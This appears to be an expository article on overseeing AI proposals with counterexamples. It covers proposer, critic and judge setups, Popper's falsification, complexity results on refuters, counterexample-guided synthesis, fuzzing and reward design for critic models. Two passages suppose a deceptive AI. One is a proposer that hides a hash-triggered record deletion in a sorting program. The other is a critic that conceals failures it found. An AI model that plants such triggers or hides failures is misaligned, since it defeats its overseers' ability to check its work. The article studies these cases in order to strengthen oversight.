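# Refuting AI proposals with counterexamples

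## Which claims a single instance can refute

A counterexample is a case that shows a general claim to be false. The number 2 refutes the claim that all prime numbers are odd, even though every other prime is odd. Mathematicians, programmers and philosophers all test claims by looking for counterexamples. AI safety researchers have a further use for them. AI systems increasingly produce programs, proofs and plans that no person has the time or skill to check in full, but a person may still be able to check one failure that another AI system has found.

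### The oversight problem

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight in training, and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. It reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols in production. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) stresses that the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review, and oversight of this kind has to stay reliable even then.

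In oversight through criticism, an AI system called the proposer offers a solution, argument or plan. An AI critic looks for flaws in it, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides whether the criticism stands. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a language model to work out from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has violated. Suppose the proposer reports that the company broke no pollution law, and the critic points to one page with a discharge reading above the legal limit. The judge can then read that page and one statute instead of the whole archive.

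### Universal claims and counterexamples

The shortcut works because the proposer's report was a universal claim, a claim that something holds in every case of a stated kind. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, a study of whether language models can find the errors in faulty programs, split such a claim into a set of conditions H and a proposition P:

For every x, if H(x) then P(x).

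A counterexample is a case x* that meets the claim's conditions, H(x*), but for which the claim's conclusion, P(x*), is false.

A single instance refutes the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero upwards. Here H(n) means "n is a whole number, zero or greater" and P(n) means "n² + n + 41 is prime". The formula gives 41, 43, 47 and 53 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and keeps giving primes up to n = 39, where the value is 1601. At n = 40 it gives 1600 + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim is false despite the forty primes before it. Someone new to the formula can confirm this with one multiplication, without knowing why it produces so many primes.

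A counterexample must meet the claim's conditions and fail its conclusion. Suppose the claim is that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The case n = 40 refutes it, because the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. The case n = ½ gives 41.75, which is not prime either, but it doesn't refute the claim because ½ is not a whole number. If the proposer had claimed only that the formula gives primes for whole numbers from 0 to 39, then 40 would also fall outside the conditions, and the claim would be true.

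The same structure appears when AI systems write rules that decide who may open which files, as they already do. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes an access request as a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource, and a context such as the time or the network. Suppose a company wants a rule that lets contractors read project files and never lets a contractor read payroll data. The proposer writes a rule that lets contractors read anything whose path begins with "project-", and claims that it meets the requirement. The claim is that for every request x, if x is a contractor's request to read payroll data, the rule denies x.

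The critic replies with one request: the principal is Dana, a contractor; the action is "read"; the resource is "project-payroll/march.csv"; and the context is a weekday morning on the office network. The rule permits it. To confirm this, the judge looks up Dana's status, checks the file's contents, and submits the request to the software that enforces the rule. The judge doesn't need to understand the policy's other rules, of which there may be hundreds. The mistake is realistic. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that should give developers access to "project-data/\*" but gives them access to "project-\*" instead.

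Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, measured how often current models get such rules wrong. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for policies in Cedar, a language for access rules, and compared each policy with a plan of formal checks. In a single attempt at each of 375 test scenarios, both models wrote valid Cedar more than 97% of the time, but GPT-6 Astra passed every check in only 33.6% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5 in 30.7%. In one of their examples, a company lets finance managers issue payments only during business hours and only for approved invoices, but managers on the corporate network are exempt from the approval requirement. The obvious way to write this puts the network exception in a separate rule, which also lets a manager on the corporate network issue a payment at 11 p.m. A reader can easily miss this mistake in the policy, but is unlikely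 to dispute it after seeing the late-night request.

### What makes a refutation decisive

A refutation is decisive if the judge can confirm it without trusting the critic. The case must be admissible, meaning that it meets the claim's conditions. The judge must also be able to confirm the failure, and what happened must contradict the claim.

Admissibility is often the easiest of these to check by machine. If Dana became an employee last month, her request meets none of the conditions, and the rule may still be sound. In the programming problems that Sinha and colleagues used, the problem statement specifies the format and permitted range of the inputs, so a failure on an input outside that range doesn't show that the program is incorrect. They therefore ran a validator, a program that decides whether a proposed case is admissible, before looking at the result.

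To confirm the failure, Sinha and colleagues ran the suspect program and a correct solution on the same input and compared the outputs. The correct solution supplies the reference answer, which everyone accepts as correct when deciding whether the proposal failed. This comparison works only when a problem has one correct output, so they excluded problems that accept several. The prime formula needs no reference answer, since the factors of 1681 show that it isn't prime. For Dana's request, the company's requirement supplies the reference answer, which is "deny". Many proposals have neither a program to run nor an agreed answer, so the judge must go back to weighing arguments.

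The hardest part can be deciding whether the claim forbids the outcome, because people state requirements loosely. Vatsa and colleagues contrast two kinds of software defect. A program that writes past the end of its allotted memory sets off an automatic detector and crashes, and nobody needs to know what the program was for. But if user A can read user B's record, that is a defect only if a policy forbids it, and the code does not contain the policy. In their example, a musician wants band members to be able to download the tracks of her new album. If the system records only that a person has the role "band member", then a member of any band may download them. A download by another band's drummer is a counterexample to what she meant but not to what the system recorded, and no later check can reveal the difference. Their remedy is to have a reviewer, either a person or a model, approve each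 small piece of the formal requirement before the AI writes the policy. The requirements still leave some requests open, and the final policy may allow or deny those, so showing that it allows one of them does not refute it.

All this applies to a critic that exhibits a failure. A critic can also merely allege a flaw, for instance by objecting that the path pattern in the contractor rule is too broad and probably exposes sensitive files. This objection is correct in Dana's company, but the judge has nothing to run and must either follow the critic's reasoning about how the company names its files or take its word. A critic could object just as fluently to a safe rule. The allegation is still useful as a hint about where to search, and a good critic will often start with an allegation and end with a request like Dana's.

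A proof that a counterexample exists falls between the two. A mathematician can reject the prime formula without computing any of its values, by citing the theorem that no non-constant polynomial with whole-number coefficients gives a prime for every whole number. That refutation is decisive for a judge who can follow the proof, but far fewer people can do that than can multiply 41 by 41.

### Popper's asymmetry

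The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) on the difference between refuting a universal claim and confirming one. A single statement about a particular case can contradict a universal claim, but no collection of such statements entails one. The refutation works by modus tollens, which means that if a claim implies a certain result in a certain case and that result does not occur, the claim is false. Popper compared laws of nature to prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine, so one working machine would refute it.

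A single instance can prove an existential claim, which asserts that something exists, but cannot refute it. One white raven proves that white ravens exist, but no number of black ones proves that they don't, because nobody can search the whole world. Popper pointed out that the logic itself is symmetric, since the denial of every universal claim is an existential claim and vice versa. The asymmetry arises because observers report particular cases, which can only refute universal claims or establish existential ones.

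However, he did not think that one stray observation should overturn a theory. In the chapter *Falsifiability* he requires a reproducible effect, which researchers have to describe in a further hypothesis that survives testing. His reason was that experimental physicists know of apparent effects that recur in one laboratory for a while and then vanish, and nobody should give up a theory for one of those.

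The counterexamples described so far meet this requirement. Anyone can repeat the multiplication, or submit Dana's request to the same rule again and get the same reply. Claims about a language model's behaviour are harder to check, because a model may respond differently to the same prompt on different runs. If a model reveals a password once in a thousand runs, the claim that it never does so is false. But when a critic reports such a leak, the judge needs a rerun or a log that the critic could not have altered to know that it happened. Even then, the proposer may revise the claim or change an auxiliary assumption, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists among the responses to falsification.

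### Claims that one instance leaves standing

Much of what people want to know about an AI proposal is not a universal claim. The table shows how one instance affects each of five types of claim.

| Type of claim | Example | One instance against it | One instance in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | The rule never lets a contractor read payroll data | Refutes it | Leaves it open |
| Existential | Some request lets a manager pay an invoice | Leaves it open | Proves it |
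| Statistical | The rule decides 99% of requests correctly | Leaves it open; counts as one observation | Leaves it open; counts as one observation |
| Comparative | Rule A is safer than rule B | Refutes it only if it means "in every case" | Leaves it open |
| Forecast | It will rain here tomorrow | Refutes it, once the day has come | Confirms it, once the day has come |

Real requirements mix these types. The plans that Zhou and colleagues use contain ceiling checks (the policy must permit nothing beyond a stated bound), floor checks (it must permit everything in a stated set) and liveness checks (it must permit at least one request of a given kind, so that people can still do their work). Ceilings and floors are universal claims, and when a policy fails one, the checking software can usually return a specific request that violates it. Liveness checks are existential claims. A policy fails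 one only if it permits no request of the required kind, so no single request can show the failure.

Statistical claims are hard to refute with a single instance, as Popper illustrated with a coin. The hypothesis that a coin lands heads half the time makes a long series of nothing but heads very improbable, but it does not exclude that or any other finite series of tosses. Physicists do reject probability hypotheses, but they first have to decide how improbable a result must be to count as ruled out, and they need many observations. A critic that finds one wrong decision by a rule said to be 99% accurate has not refuted the claim, because the claim allows for some errors.

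A comparative claim can also be a universal one. "Rule A is at least as strict as rule B" means that B permits every request that A permits, so one request that A permits and B denies refutes it. When such a comparison fails, Cedar's analysis software returns a request that refutes it. "Rule A is safer than rule B" usually means only that A does better on the whole, so one bad decision by A may matter little if B makes ten. It helps to have the proposer say which kind of claim is meant before the critic looks for a counterexample.

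Popper accepted the forecast "It will rain here tomorrow" as a testable statement and rejected "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which no weather could contradict. In oversight, however, a judge who must decide today whether to adopt a plan cannot use a counterexample that will not exist until next year. And a dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain.

### When the search finds nothing

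A failed search for counterexamples does not prove a universal claim. A critic that tested the prime formula on the first forty whole numbers would find no failure, but the next number refutes the claim. Software tests have the same limit, since they check behaviour on only a finite list of cases and a failure may lie outside it.

A search that finds no counterexample can prove a claim if it covers every case. Popper separated claims about an unlimited number of cases from claims about a finite class, such as the claim that no human being now alive is taller than eight feet, which someone could in principle check by measuring everybody. The restricted prime claim is also about a finite class, and forty checks prove it. Software can sometimes cover every case without listing them all. The Cedar tools, for example, translate a comparison between two policies into a logical formula and decide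 it for all the requests that are possible under the company's definitions. If no counterexample exists, the result proves that the formal requirement holds, but the requirement may not capture what people wanted. In 178 of 200 cases with independently compiled policies, the system of Vatsa and colleagues produced a policy that permitted exactly the same requests as the independent one.

Outside these exceptions, the value of a failed search depends on the searcher. If a critic reports a counterexample, the judge can check it without considering the critic's motives. If the critic reports that it found none, the proposal may be correct, the critic may have searched badly, or it may have hidden a failure it found. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* observes that scalable oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the AI models deserves trust, so the last possibility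 is hard to dismiss. To learn anything from such a report, the judge needs separate evidence of how often that critic finds and reports failures the judge already knows about.

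## What theory shows about finding and checking counterexamples

A critic may report no counterexample because finding one would take more computing power than anyone has. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It treats finding an answer and checking one as separate tasks, either of which can be easy while the other is hard.

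### NP and coNP

Complexity theorists call a procedure efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. A procedure that needs 2^n steps is not efficient, since each extra symbol in the input doubles the number of steps.

Their standard example is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A Boolean formula joins variables, each of them true or false, with the words "and", "or" and "not". It is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Suppose a proposer claims that no assignment satisfies this formula:

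(x or y) and (not x or y) and (x or not y)

This is a universal claim about four assignments. Setting both x and y to true refutes it, and a judge can confirm the counterexample by substituting the values. If the formula also included "and (not x or not y)", the claim would be true, because each of the four assignments would make one part false. Anyone can check four assignments by hand, but a formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10^90 of them. Nobody can test them all, even though testing any single one is still quick.

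A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient procedure can check, and in the class coNP if every "no" has one. "Is this formula satisfiable?" is in NP because a satisfying assignment certifies a "yes". "Is this formula false under every assignment?" is in coNP because a satisfying assignment is a counterexample, which certifies a "no". Other universal claims are also in coNP if their cases are short and an efficient procedure can check whether a case is admissible and whether the claim fails on it. A claim about all whole numbers does not qualify, because its smallest counterexample might have too many digits to write down.

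Every false claim in coNP therefore has a short refutation, but a true one may have no short proof. Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP differ, though the question is still open. If they do differ, no proof system with efficient checking has short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. A judge who demanded a short proof of every proposal would then have to reject some correct ones. Accepting any proposal that survives criticism avoids this problem, but the judge then depends on the critic to find a refutation when one exists.

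### A counterexample that nobody can find

A short refutation may exist but be too hard to find. SHA-256, a hash function specified in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), turns a message of almost any length into a 256-bit value. An example is the claim that no 64-byte string has the SHA-256 value h, where h is a 256-bit value chosen at random.

A 64-byte string has 512 bits, so there are 2^512 such strings but only 2^256 possible hash values, and on average 2^256 strings share each value. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the chance that no 64-byte string hashes to h is (1 − 2^−256)^(2^512), or roughly e^(−2^256), which is effectively zero. The claim is almost surely false and has an enormous number of counterexamples. Anyone who has one can prove the claim false by computing a single hash.

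Each string has a 2^−256 chance of hitting h, so finding a counterexample by trying strings one after another takes about 2^256 attempts, or 10^77. NIST's *Hash Functions* accordingly rates SHA-256's resistance to this search at 256 bits. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (Wain, 2026) reports that a ten-core Apple M4 processor ran a shortened version of the function 151 million times a second. At that speed, 2^256 attempts would take more than 10^61 years.

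Cleverer methods have helped only with shortened versions of the function, which in full scrambles its input in 64 steps. After an 18-second preparation, Wain can find a string that produces a chosen value of the 19-step version in at most 86 seconds on one processor core. The 20-step version takes 191 hours on all ten cores of the machine. The attack that covers the most steps in Wain's survey reaches 47, but it is only theoretical. It would need 2^255.6 evaluations, barely fewer than guessing.

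Nobody has proved that the full function has no shortcut. Confidence in it rests on years of failed attempts to find one, and such confidence can be misplaced. NIST also approved SHA-1, an older hash function, but deprecated it in 2011, and researchers later produced pairs of different messages with the same SHA-1 value. Such pairs must also exist for SHA-256, because there are more 64-byte strings than values. This counting argument refutes the claim that no two strings share a value, but it doesn't identify a pair that does.

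The hash example also shows how a proposer could hide a failure. Suppose it writes a program that sorts records correctly unless the SHA-256 hash of the input is h, when it deletes a record. The claim that the program sorts every 64-byte input correctly is almost surely false. A critic that reads the code can point to the comparison with h, but it cannot produce an input that triggers the deletion. The proposer already knows such an input if it got h by hashing a string it chose. The judge has to decide without a counterexample, and it should reject the program because a program meant only to sort records has no need for that comparison.

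### Algorithms that reveal their own errors

With the hash function, the critic has to find an input that hashes to a value someone else chose. It has a better chance of refuting a proposed SAT solver, because it can use the solver's answers to look for the error.

Suppose a proposer offers an efficient program B and claims that it correctly decides whether any formula is satisfiable. Most complexity theorists believe that no efficient program can do this. This conjecture is called P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions that an efficient procedure can answer outright. If the conjecture is true, B must be wrong about some formula, but the conjecture does not identify which one. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case ...*, proved that an efficient search can come close to identifying such a formula.

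Their lemma concerns any deterministic program B that takes at most n^a steps on formulas of length n, for some constant a. If P ≠ NP, a procedure exists that takes n, a and the code of B and outputs at most three formulas. For infinitely many n, B is wrong about at least one of them. The procedure runs in n^(d·a²) steps, where d is a constant, and the length of each formula is either n or polynomial in n^a.

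The procedure begins by testing B for consistency. If B classifies a formula as satisfiable, the procedure picks a variable, sets it first to true and then to false, and runs B on both resulting formulas. The original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of these is, so if B classifies both as unsatisfiable, at least one of its three answers is wrong, and the procedure outputs the three formulas. If B classifies one as satisfiable, the procedure continues with that formula until every variable has a value, then checks whether the values satisfy the original. If they don't, B has classified a plainly false formula as satisfiable.

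Call this search S. Whenever S outputs "yes", it also outputs a satisfying assignment, so its "yes" is never wrong. The statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length n for which S finds no satisfying assignment" is an NP statement, because the formula and an assignment that satisfies it together form a certificate. A standard translation turns this statement into a Boolean formula F that is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true. If P ≠ NP, S must fail at infinitely many lengths, and F is satisfiable for each of them.

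The procedure then runs S on F, and every outcome exposes an error:

- S catches B in an inconsistency, which gives up to three formulas, one of them decided wrongly.
- B says that F is unsatisfiable, so B is wrong about F.
- S finds an assignment that satisfies F. The assignment spells out a satisfiable formula on which S fails. Running S on that formula either catches B in an inconsistency or shows B answering "no" to a satisfiable formula.

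The search does not depend on P ≠ NP. Gutfreund and colleagues remark that if P = NP, a correct efficient solver exists. In that case, a critic could use the solver to look for a formula on which B gives a different answer.

A judge may need more than three formulas, one of which B decided wrongly. An inconsistency proves that B makes mistakes, but when B calls F unsatisfiable, the judge has no satisfying assignment to show that this is wrong. *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2009) proves that such an assignment can be produced for search algorithms, which output a satisfying assignment or report that there is none. If P ≠ NP, then for every efficient search algorithm A there is an efficient procedure that, for infinitely many n, outputs a formula of length n on which A reports no assignment, together with an assignment that satisfies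 it. The judge can confirm A's mistake by substituting the values, even though nobody involved can solve SAT. The paper also proves a version for algorithms that use randomness.

These theorems guarantee less than a working critic would need. They require B's code and a bound on its running time, because F describes B's whole computation. A critic that can only send questions to B cannot write F. The search is also efficient only in the theoretical sense. If B takes n³ steps, the procedure takes n^(9d), and F can be very long. A language model that judges formulas is an efficient program in this sense too, but F would have to encode every multiplication by the model's billions of weights. The guarantee holds for infinitely many n but not for all, so it does not ensure an error at any particular length.

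### Errors that are easy to produce and hard to confirm

In *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences*, Chen, Jin, Santhanam and colleagues (2022) asked how far beyond SAT this extends. For an algorithm A that is supposed to compute a function f, they define a refuter as an efficient procedure that takes n and prints an n-bit string. A must compute f incorrectly on that string for infinitely many n.

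They proved that refuters exist for many hard problems. The theorem covers several classes of problems, including NP, PSPACE (problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) and EXP (problems solvable in exponential time). If one of these classes is not contained in P, then every efficient algorithm for a complete, paddable problem in that class has a refuter. A problem is complete if every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and paddable if its instances can be lengthened without changing the answers.

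The standard PSPACE-complete problem asks whether formulas such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z ..." are true, and researchers do not believe that the answers have short certificates. An efficient critic could therefore output an instance on which the algorithm is wrong, while neither the critic nor the judge could confirm the mistake. Chen and colleagues call this very counterintuitive. For oversight, it means that a counterexample can be correct and easy to produce without settling whether the proposal is wrong.

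Researchers can also prove that some algorithms must be wrong somewhere without knowing an efficient way to produce the inputs on which they fail. One example is the task of telling whether a long string of bits has more ones or more zeros, when the share of ones differs from one half by more than ε. Any randomised algorithm for this task needs to read about 1/ε² bits, so one that reads far fewer must fail on some strings. The proof is a long-standing textbook result, but Chen and colleagues show that if very simple circuits could print such strings for every algorithm that reads too few bits, with ε small enough, then P ≠ NP would follow. Producing these strings could thus be as hard as settling the best-known open question in the field.

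Some false claims have no efficient deterministic refuter. One example is the claim that, for every string of n bits, some program at least two bits shorter prints it within t(n) steps, where t grows faster than any polynomial. Fewer than 2^(n−1) programs are that short and each prints at most one string, so more than half of the 2^n strings are counterexamples. A critic that picks a string by tossing a coin n times will therefore find one more often than not. But an efficient deterministic procedure can produce counterexamples for only finitely many n. If it printed one for a large n, its code together with n would be a short program that prints the string within t(n) steps, so the string would not be a counterexample.

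The coin-tossing critic can give the judge a string that probably refutes the claim, but to confirm this the judge would have to show that no shorter program outputs the string.

### "For every x there is a y"

The claim about short programs has two quantifiers: for every string there is a program. In general form, such a claim reads:

For every x there is a y such that R(x, y).

Many mathematical conjectures claim that for every x there is some y such that R(x, y) holds. To refute such a claim, a critic must find a case x* and show that R(x*, y) is false for every y. Naming x* is not enough, because the statement that no y works is itself a universal claim that the critic must establish.

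Suppose a company runs three jobs on three servers. Each job needs 6 units of capacity and each server has 10. The proposer claims that if any one server fails, the company can rearrange the jobs so that all three keep running. The critic answers, "Server A fails." To accept this as a refutation, the judge must know that no arrangement works on the other two servers. The judge can check all eight arrangements, or notice that one server would have to take at least two jobs, which need 12 units. A judge who only compared the total load of 18 units with the remaining capacity of 20 would have wrongly sided with the proposer.

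Forty jobs of various sizes can be assigned to the ten remaining servers in 10^40 ways. Sometimes a short argument shows that none of these assignments works, for example if the jobs together need more capacity than the servers have. If the total capacity is sufficient but the jobs still can't be divided among the servers, there may be no short argument, and a critic who correctly says the jobs don't fit may be unable to prove it.

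The judge can shift some of the work to the proposer. Once the critic has named the failure of server A, the judge asks the proposer for an arrangement and adds up the load on each server. If the arrangement works, the critic's case was not a counterexample. If the proposer offers nothing that works, the judge has reason to doubt the claim but has not refuted it, since a better planner might have found an arrangement. The proposer can also answer with a universal claim, such as that its arrangement handles every pattern of demand, and the critic may then reply with a pattern that overloads a server. Complexity results on AI debate build on exchanges of this kind, with many more turns.

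Theorists study a related exchange called a student–teacher game. A Student with limited computing power proposes an answer, and if it is wrong, a Teacher replies with a counterexample and the Student may try again. *Parallelism and Adaptivity in Student-Teacher Witnessing* (2026) shows that one more round lets the Student solve problems it could not solve before, even if it could already submit many answers in each round. Submitting more answers at once therefore does not fully replace seeing a counterexample before the next attempt. Any such result must assume at least that P ≠ NP, since otherwise the Student could find the answer alone.

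But a Student may keep failing however good the counterexamples are. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) considers a circuit that turns strings of n bits into longer strings. The Student has to name a longer string that the circuit never outputs, and at least half of the longer strings qualify. When the Student names a wrong one, the Teacher replies with an input that produces it, which anyone can check by running the circuit once. The paper proves that, under a plausible assumption about pseudorandom generators, no deterministic efficient Student is sure to succeed within k rounds, where k can be any polynomial in n. For each such Student, there is a circuit, larger than k, and a Teacher that together defeat it. Each counterexample rules out one wrong answer but may reveal little about the right ones.

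### What random tests can show

When nobody knows where a proposal might fail, the simplest search is to test it on random cases. Let p be the share of cases on which it fails. A single random test misses the failures with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a program fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. The tester needs about 690,000 tests for an even chance and about three million for a 95% chance. Random testing suits common failures, but it has no realistic chance of triggering the deletion in the hash example, where each random input has a 2^−256 probability of triggering it.

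The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate p when n tests find no failure. If p were so high that (1 − p)^n fell below 0.05, the chance of seeing no failure would have been less than one in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives about 3/n, which is the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Statisticians use it for n above 30.

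After 10,000 clean tests, the 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A clean result does little to distinguish between rates below that limit. A program that fails once in a million inputs would pass all 10,000 tests 99% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would still pass them 37% of the time. Over 100 million uses, the first would fail about 100 times and the second about 10,000 times.

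Medical researchers face this problem when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a result does not show the treatment to be harmless, and advises readers to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Thoroughness matters because a tester that notices only half of the failures observes them at a rate of p/2, which doubles the limit on p to 6/n. A critic that overlooks or conceals most failures can therefore run a very large number of tests and still provide almost no assurance.

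The rule also assumes independent draws from an unlimited supply of cases. Ten thousand tests generated from one template may amount to far fewer independent ones. But if the number of cases is finite, a clean result can be stronger than the rule suggests. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and a tester has tried a random 990 of them without a failure. If exactly one of the 1,000 is bad, the chance that the tester missed it is 1%.

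Every failure rate also depends on how the cases are sampled. Gutfreund and colleagues turned their search for errors into a sampler that picks at random from at most six formulas. If P ≠ NP, for infinitely many lengths the program B is wrong about the chosen formula with probability at least one in six. Yet B may be right about nearly every formula that engineers give it, so a proposer that claims a 99.9% success rate has to specify which cases that rate covers.

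Suppose it does, and a tester draws 1,000 of those cases at random and finds one failure. This does not refute the claim, because a program that is exactly 99.9% reliable fails once in 1,000 tests on average. The chance that it fails at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The chance of at least two failures is 26%, and of at least three, 8%. The chance of at least four is about 2%, which is below the customary 5% threshold. A single failure does not confirm the claim either, because a program that is only 99.6% reliable would produce at most one failure in about 9% of such 1,000-case samples.

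The kind of claim also determines who may choose the cases. A critic attacking a universal claim can pick the most awkward input it can think of, because any admissible failure counts, however rare. If a critic presents four failures of a program said to be 99.9% reliable, the judge learns nothing about the failure rate without knowing how the critic selected its cases and how many it tried, since it might have searched through millions. To test the reliability claim, the judge has to draw cases at random, or use a procedure that neither the critic nor the proposer can influence, and count every failure among them.

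## How an AI critic is set to search for counterexamples

A critic can study a proposal and aim its tests at the weak points, whereas random test cases don't depend on the proposal. The proposer can then use each failure to make a better next attempt. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a formal specification, built software that did both before anyone trained language models as critics.

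### Counterexample-guided synthesis

In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a learner proposes a program that is correct on every example collected so far, and a verifier searches for an input on which the program violates the specification. If the verifier finds one, that input joins the examples and the learner proposes again. If no such input exists, the loop returns the program. One early application was sketching, in which a programmer leaves gaps in a program and software fills them, as Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues described in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*.

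*Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, illustrates the loop with a program that should return the larger of two whole numbers, a and b. The specification requires that the result be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them.

| Candidate | Counterexample (a, b) | Candidate's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| return a | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| return b | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
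| return 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| return a + b | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| if a ≤ b return b, otherwise return a | none exists | | |

The learner in this run generated about 200 expressions, from short to long. It first tested each one on the stored counterexamples and discarded those that failed, so it sent only five to the verifier. "Return 1" passed this test after two rounds because the larger number in both (0, 1) and (1, 0) is 1.

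The verifier was an SMT solver, which decides logical formulas about numbers or other data. Like the Cedar tools, it covers every case without listing them, so when it finds no counterexample, the program meets the specification on every input. The specification still has to be right, because without the requirement that the result equal a or b, a program that returns |a| + |b| would also pass.

*Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains that the loop must end if the number of candidates is finite, because every round excludes at least one. It ends either with a correct program or with the finding that no candidate meets the specification. With infinitely many candidates, it may run forever, as Jha and Seshia note in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015). For instance, a learner could respond to each counterexample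 by memorising the answer to that one case, and there would always be another case it hadn't memorised. Jha and Seshia also proved that the loop can learn exactly the same classes of programs whether the verifier always returns the smallest counterexample or returns arbitrary ones. This is convenient because small counterexamples are usually easier for a judge to check.

The loop can take exponentially long in the worst case, but a few counterexamples often suffice. The University of Washington course page *Theory* gives the example of a program that should return −1, 0 or 1 according to the sign of its input. The template has five gaps, each filled with −1, 0 or 1, which makes 243 candidates. The loop found a correct one after two counterexamples, 5 and −3. A program that was wrong only in returning 1 for zero would have passed both, and only the verifier's final search could have rejected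 it.

If the verifier's search is not exhaustive, finding no counterexample does not guarantee that a candidate is correct. The verifier in *Program Sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) is a bounded model checker, which explores a program's behaviour only up to a set limit, so it can miss a failure that needs a longer input or more steps. Each counterexample it finds still excludes a wrong candidate, and if no candidate fits all the counterexamples, then none meets the specification, even if the search was incomplete.

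### Random testing and fuzzing

Most software has no complete formal specification, and solvers cannot handle much of the software that does. In these cases, engineers commonly use property testing. They write down a property that every output should have, such as the three requirements on the larger of two numbers, and a tool generates random inputs and checks whether each output has that property. When an input fails, the tool usually tries to shrink it to a simpler one that still fails.

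How often random testing finds a counterexample depends on how the tool generates inputs. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers but returns −1 when they are equal. Two random 32-bit numbers are equal about once in four billion tries. If the tool draws both numbers from 0 to 9 instead, they are equal about once in ten tries.

Fuzzing runs a program on many malformed or unusual inputs, typically to make it crash. Many fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep any input that reaches a new part, and make small changes to it. Suppose a program checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time and crashes only if all four have particular values. Random files pass all four checks about once in four billion tries. A fuzzer that detects when a file passes the first check keeps that byte and works on the second. If it always changes the right byte, it needs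 around 256 tries for each, or about a thousand in all.

Fuzzers can run unattended for weeks because they can detect a crash without a reference answer. If a program wrongly returns the smaller of two numbers without crashing, a fuzzer can catch the error only if someone supplies a property to check or the correct answer. It can't work out either from an English description of the task. A language model can read the description and the program together, notice that the programmer forgot about equal numbers, and construct a test for that case.

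### A reward for finding failures

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it make many attempts, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For a critic attacking a program B, the simplest suitable score for a proposed input x is

R(x) = 1 if H(x) holds and B(x) ≠ C(x), and 0 otherwise.

As before, H(x) means that x is admissible, and C is a reference solution. A computer can calculate this score by running the validator, B and C, so the critic cannot raise it by arguing well.

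After training, the reference solution is usually unavailable, since anyone who had one would not need the proposer's program. The critic therefore has to predict the correct output y as well as choose the input x. A counterexample is then a pair (x, y), which earns the reward only if x is admissible, C(x) = y and B(x) ≠ y. Predicting the output can be harder than choosing the input. For example, a critic can easily guess that a route-planning program will fail on a large map with many ties, but finding the shortest route on that map takes much more work.

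The critic also has to earn the reward often enough to learn from it. Two of the critics described below are trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares each score with the group's average. If one attempt in a group of 16 scores 1 and the rest score 0, training pushes the model strongly towards the successful attempt. If all 16 score 0, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. A critic that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would have a success in only 1.6% of its groups.

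### ATGen: training against harder programs

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, trained critics of this kind from two small open models, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They took 3,000 programming problems from the APPS and Codeforces collections and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write solutions until they had 16,822 faulty programs for training and 911 for testing. Each problem came with a correct solution and a set of human-written tests.

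The reward has three equally weighted parts. The critic earns the first if its predicted output is correct, the second if that output is correct and the faulty program fails the test, and the third if its answer follows the required format. A correctly formatted test with the right output therefore earns two thirds of the maximum even if the faulty program passes it, so the critic can learn from partial success early in training.

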